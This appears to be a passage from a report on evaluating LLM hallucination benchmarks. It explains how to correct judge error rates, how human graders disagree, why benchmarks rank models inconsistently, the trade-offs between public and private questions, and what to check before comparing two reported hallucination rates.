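A judge can miss false claims or raise false alarms about true ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from medical testing. For a hallucination rate, it becomes:

*True rate* = (*measured rate* − *false alarm rate*) ÷ (*catch rate* − *false alarm rate*)

Suppose a judge flags 88% of false claims but also wrongly flags 12% of true ones. If it measures a hallucination rate of 30%, the true rate is (30 − 12) ÷ (88 − 12), or about 24%. Out of 1,000 claims, 237 would be false, and the judge would flag 209 of them. It would also flag 92 of the 763 true claims, for a total of 301, or about 30%.

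| True hallucination rate | Rate this judge would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 73% |

The judge overstates low error rates and understates high ones, which makes models look more alike than they are. If a model's error rate fell from 10% to 5%, the reported rate would fall only from 20% to 16%. A judge can report a very low rate only if it almost never marks correct claims as wrong. OpenAI's judge marked only 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as wrong, so it must meet this standard, but the figure doesn't show how many false claims it missed.

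The 24% is an illustration, not a corrected HalluHard score. A judge that catches 88% of false claims and rarely flags true ones can't produce a rate above 88%, yet HalluHard's rates on research questions go up to 96.9%. Its judge must therefore catch nearly all unsupported claims, at least from the weakest models, and more of its mistakes may be false alarms.

An agreement rate can't replace the two figures in the formula. If 85% of the claims in a sample were unsupported, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the human graders 85% of the time.

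The correction also adds uncertainty. If people had checked the judge on 60 false and 60 true claims, the corrected rate in the example would be 24% plus or minus about 9 points, even with 1,500 claims in the main test. Nearly all of that margin comes from the small human check, so running the judge on more claims would hardly narrow it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that one correction for the judge's errors may not suit every model. Suppose that 20% of model A's claims and 18% of model B's are false, but B writes in a more technical style, so the judge wrongly flags 20% of its true claims, compared with 12% of A's. The measured rates are 27% for A and 32% for B. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for A gives 20% and 27%, which widens the gap even though B has the lower true rate.

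Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, using answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured judge quality as the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. People therefore need to check some answers from every model in a comparison.

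It is practical for a research team to correct a classifier's results with hand-labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 of them, and calculated its margins of error by resampling whole papers rather than single items.

### When experts disagree

The human check of SciFactCheck, the benchmark of scientific paragraphs, produced much weaker agreement than HalluHard's. In each of the five fields, Abu Ahmad and colleagues recruited two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree. The annotators decided whether each of 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar was a scientific statement that needed checking and, if so, whether the evidence supported it.

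The table gives the raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Compared | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | Does the claim need checking? | 77% | 0.29 |
| Two annotators | Is it supported? | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and annotators | Is it supported? | 69% | 0.27 |
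| OpenFActScore and annotators | Is it supported? | 61% | 0.05 |

OpenFActScore did barely better than chance. VeriScore agreed with the two annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but they had used its search results as their main evidence, which probably helped it. The annotators' agreement on whether claims were supported was highest in the life sciences, with a kappa of 0.57. In the arts and humanities, they agreed on 73% of claims, but the kappa was 0.06 because chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

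Graders also disagree over which claims to check, which changes the error rate. If an answer contains 20 claims and three are false, a grader who checks them all reports 15%, while one who skips eight true claims as too obvious or too vague reports 25%.

Checking whether references exist worked better. One annotator judged CiteVal's verdict correct for 104 of 115 references. Of the 35 references that existed, 10 had nothing to do with the topic, and all 10 were in the arts and humanities. So CiteVal's scores are fairly good evidence about invented references, but small differences in the claim-checking scores mean little.

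### Another judge, another ranking

Herron, Yin and Wang (2025), in *SciTrust 2.0*, a test of trustworthiness in science from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, graded the same models in several ways. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from scientific review articles. These are the results for chemistry, where lower is better in the first two columns of figures and higher is better in the last:

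| Model | Hallucination rate, SelfCheckNLI | Hallucination rate, Lynx-8B | Quality score from GPT-4o (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7% | 39% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 23% | 91% | 0.78 |
| FORGE-L | 45% | 86% | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 61% | 0.64 |
| Darwin 1.5 7B | 50% | 73% | 0.31 |
| SciGLM 6B | 51% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Galactica 120B | 54% | 68% | 0.30 |

Claude ranked second when scored by SelfCheckNLI and last when scored by Lynx-8B. In the other three sciences, it again ranked second with SelfCheckNLI, and last or second to last with Lynx-8B.

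The two detectors measure different things. SelfCheckNLI has the model answer the same question several times and looks for contradictions, so a model that makes the same mistake every time passes. Lynx-8B compares the answer with the reference answer, and may flag a true detail that the reference leaves out. That would penalise detailed answers and could explain Claude's result. GPT-4o also placed Claude second, which suggests that Lynx-8B's ranking is the outlier, but GPT-4o was comparing the answers with references it had written itself. All three methods ranked o4-mini first, so that finding is fairly reliable, although its hallucination rate could be 7% or 39%.

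*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, a wider study by Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, covered 37 models and found that hallucination metrics often fail to match human judgement. Language models used as judges, GPT-4 in particular, did best overall.

Good results on a detection benchmark don't settle which detector to trust. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got near-perfect scores on widely used detection benchmarks with a simple measure of text similarity, because the way the benchmarks were built had left clues to the correct labels. When they removed such clues, most of the established methods performed little better than chance. The exceptions were two detectors that read a model's internal activity, one of which was their own.

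A model's score depends on the task as well as the judge. *HalluBench* (Şenyayla and Onan, July 2026) tested ten models on four kinds of task: answering open questions, answering questions across languages, checking scientific claims, and judging other models' answers. It found that hallucination varied strongly with the task and that different tasks call for different metrics. On misleading open questions, the best models beat the smallest by up to 15% on exact matches and 20% on F1, so the size of the lead depended on the metric. The models' ranking can also change, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in Google's FACTS suite.

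### Should the questions be public?

In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that developers should be able to run a benchmark on their own computers as often as they like. They also argue that its questions, code and scores should be public, and that experts in the field should help from the start.

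The researchers' case for involving experts draws on a mistake in their own study. They compared experts' answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnosis. A political consultant helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and asked a physician only to answer them. Their automatic metrics rated the physician's answers as more hallucinated than the model's.

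The metrics penalised answers that made many factual claims without naming sources, which is how doctors normally talk to patients. When the researchers pressed the physician for a source, the physician answered "med school". This is weak evidence, because it comes from one physician and an old model. It shows that the metrics were unsuitable, but not that earlier advice would have fixed them, although a doctor would probably have spotted the problem before anyone calculated a score.

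Expert time is expensive, but Norman and colleagues argue that good questions remain useful through many generations of models, each of which soon becomes obsolete. They doubt that companies will pay for enough questions, because competitors could use any that a company published.

The main reason to keep questions private is leakage. Once questions and answers are online, developers may include them in training data, deliberately or not, and a model can then recall the answers. Google keeps some FACTS questions private for this reason, and AA-Omniscience no longer includes the questions that Artificial Analysis had published. Source texts can leak too. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the science-tuned models in particular may have trained on the survey papers behind their prompts. Such training would normally raise those models' scores, so it can't explain why they did worse.

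A benchmark with both public and private questions can test for leakage, because a model that has seen the public ones in training should do better on them. In *DefAn* (2025), which has both, the highest rate of answers that did not fit the prompt was 95% on the public questions and 94% on the private ones. This is only weak evidence against leakage, since those are the worst results and leakage would show up in the best ones.

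However, outsiders can't check a private test's questions for faults, so they have to trust its owner to find them. The physicists who repaired more than half of CMT-Benchmark's questions could do so only because they could read them.

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, limits leakage by generating new questions for each test. This means the method can be public, but models tested at different times face different questions, which adds some noise to the comparison. For most benchmarks, a sensible compromise would be to publish the rules, the grading code and a sample of questions, and let outside experts inspect the rest in confidence.

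### Filters and new versions

A test can also favour one model because of how its makers chose the questions. Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, including 80 that both fail. If the tester keeps only the 200 questions that A failed, A's error rate is 100% and B's is 40%, although both had an error rate of 20% on the full set. If A answers the 200 questions again, it will probably get some right, but the comparison will still be unfair to A.

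HaluEval-Wild deliberately selected questions that Alpaca struggled with, which makes the benchmark harder for Alpaca than for other models. SimpleQA has a milder version of this problem. It includes only questions that an OpenAI model got wrong at least once, so it is probably slightly harder for OpenAI's models of that period than for other companies' models.

The same model's hallucination rate can change with the mix of questions. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (2025), 31.4% of chatbot answers contained hallucinations, but the rate was 60.0% for questions about mathematics and numbers. Doubling the share of those questions would raise the overall rate.

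Artificial Analysis replaced both the judge and the questions for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. When testers do this, they can tell how much each change affected the scores only by running the old and new judges on the same answers.

### What to check before comparing two rates

Two tests of GPT-5.2's reasoning version, both apparently with web search, gave hallucination rates of 38.2% and 5.8%. The table lists what to check before concluding that one of them is wrong.

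| Check | HalluHard: 38.2% | OpenAI's test: 5.8% |
|---|---|---|
| What does the percentage count? | Claims in three fields, whole answers in code | Whole answers |
| What counts as a failure? | A bad citation, even for a true claim, or invented code | A major factual error |
| Where do the questions come from? | Difficult questions in four specialist fields | Prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use |
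| Who or what grades the answers? | GPT-5-mini, with web search | A judge model with web access |
| Who runs the test? | Outside researchers | The model's developer |

These differences are large enough for both rates to be right. If two rates match on the first four points, the reader can then compare the gap between them with its margin of error, which should be calculated from whole answers or conversations rather than single claims. For rates of a few per cent, the reader also needs the judge's false alarm rate, because false alarms could account for most of the score.
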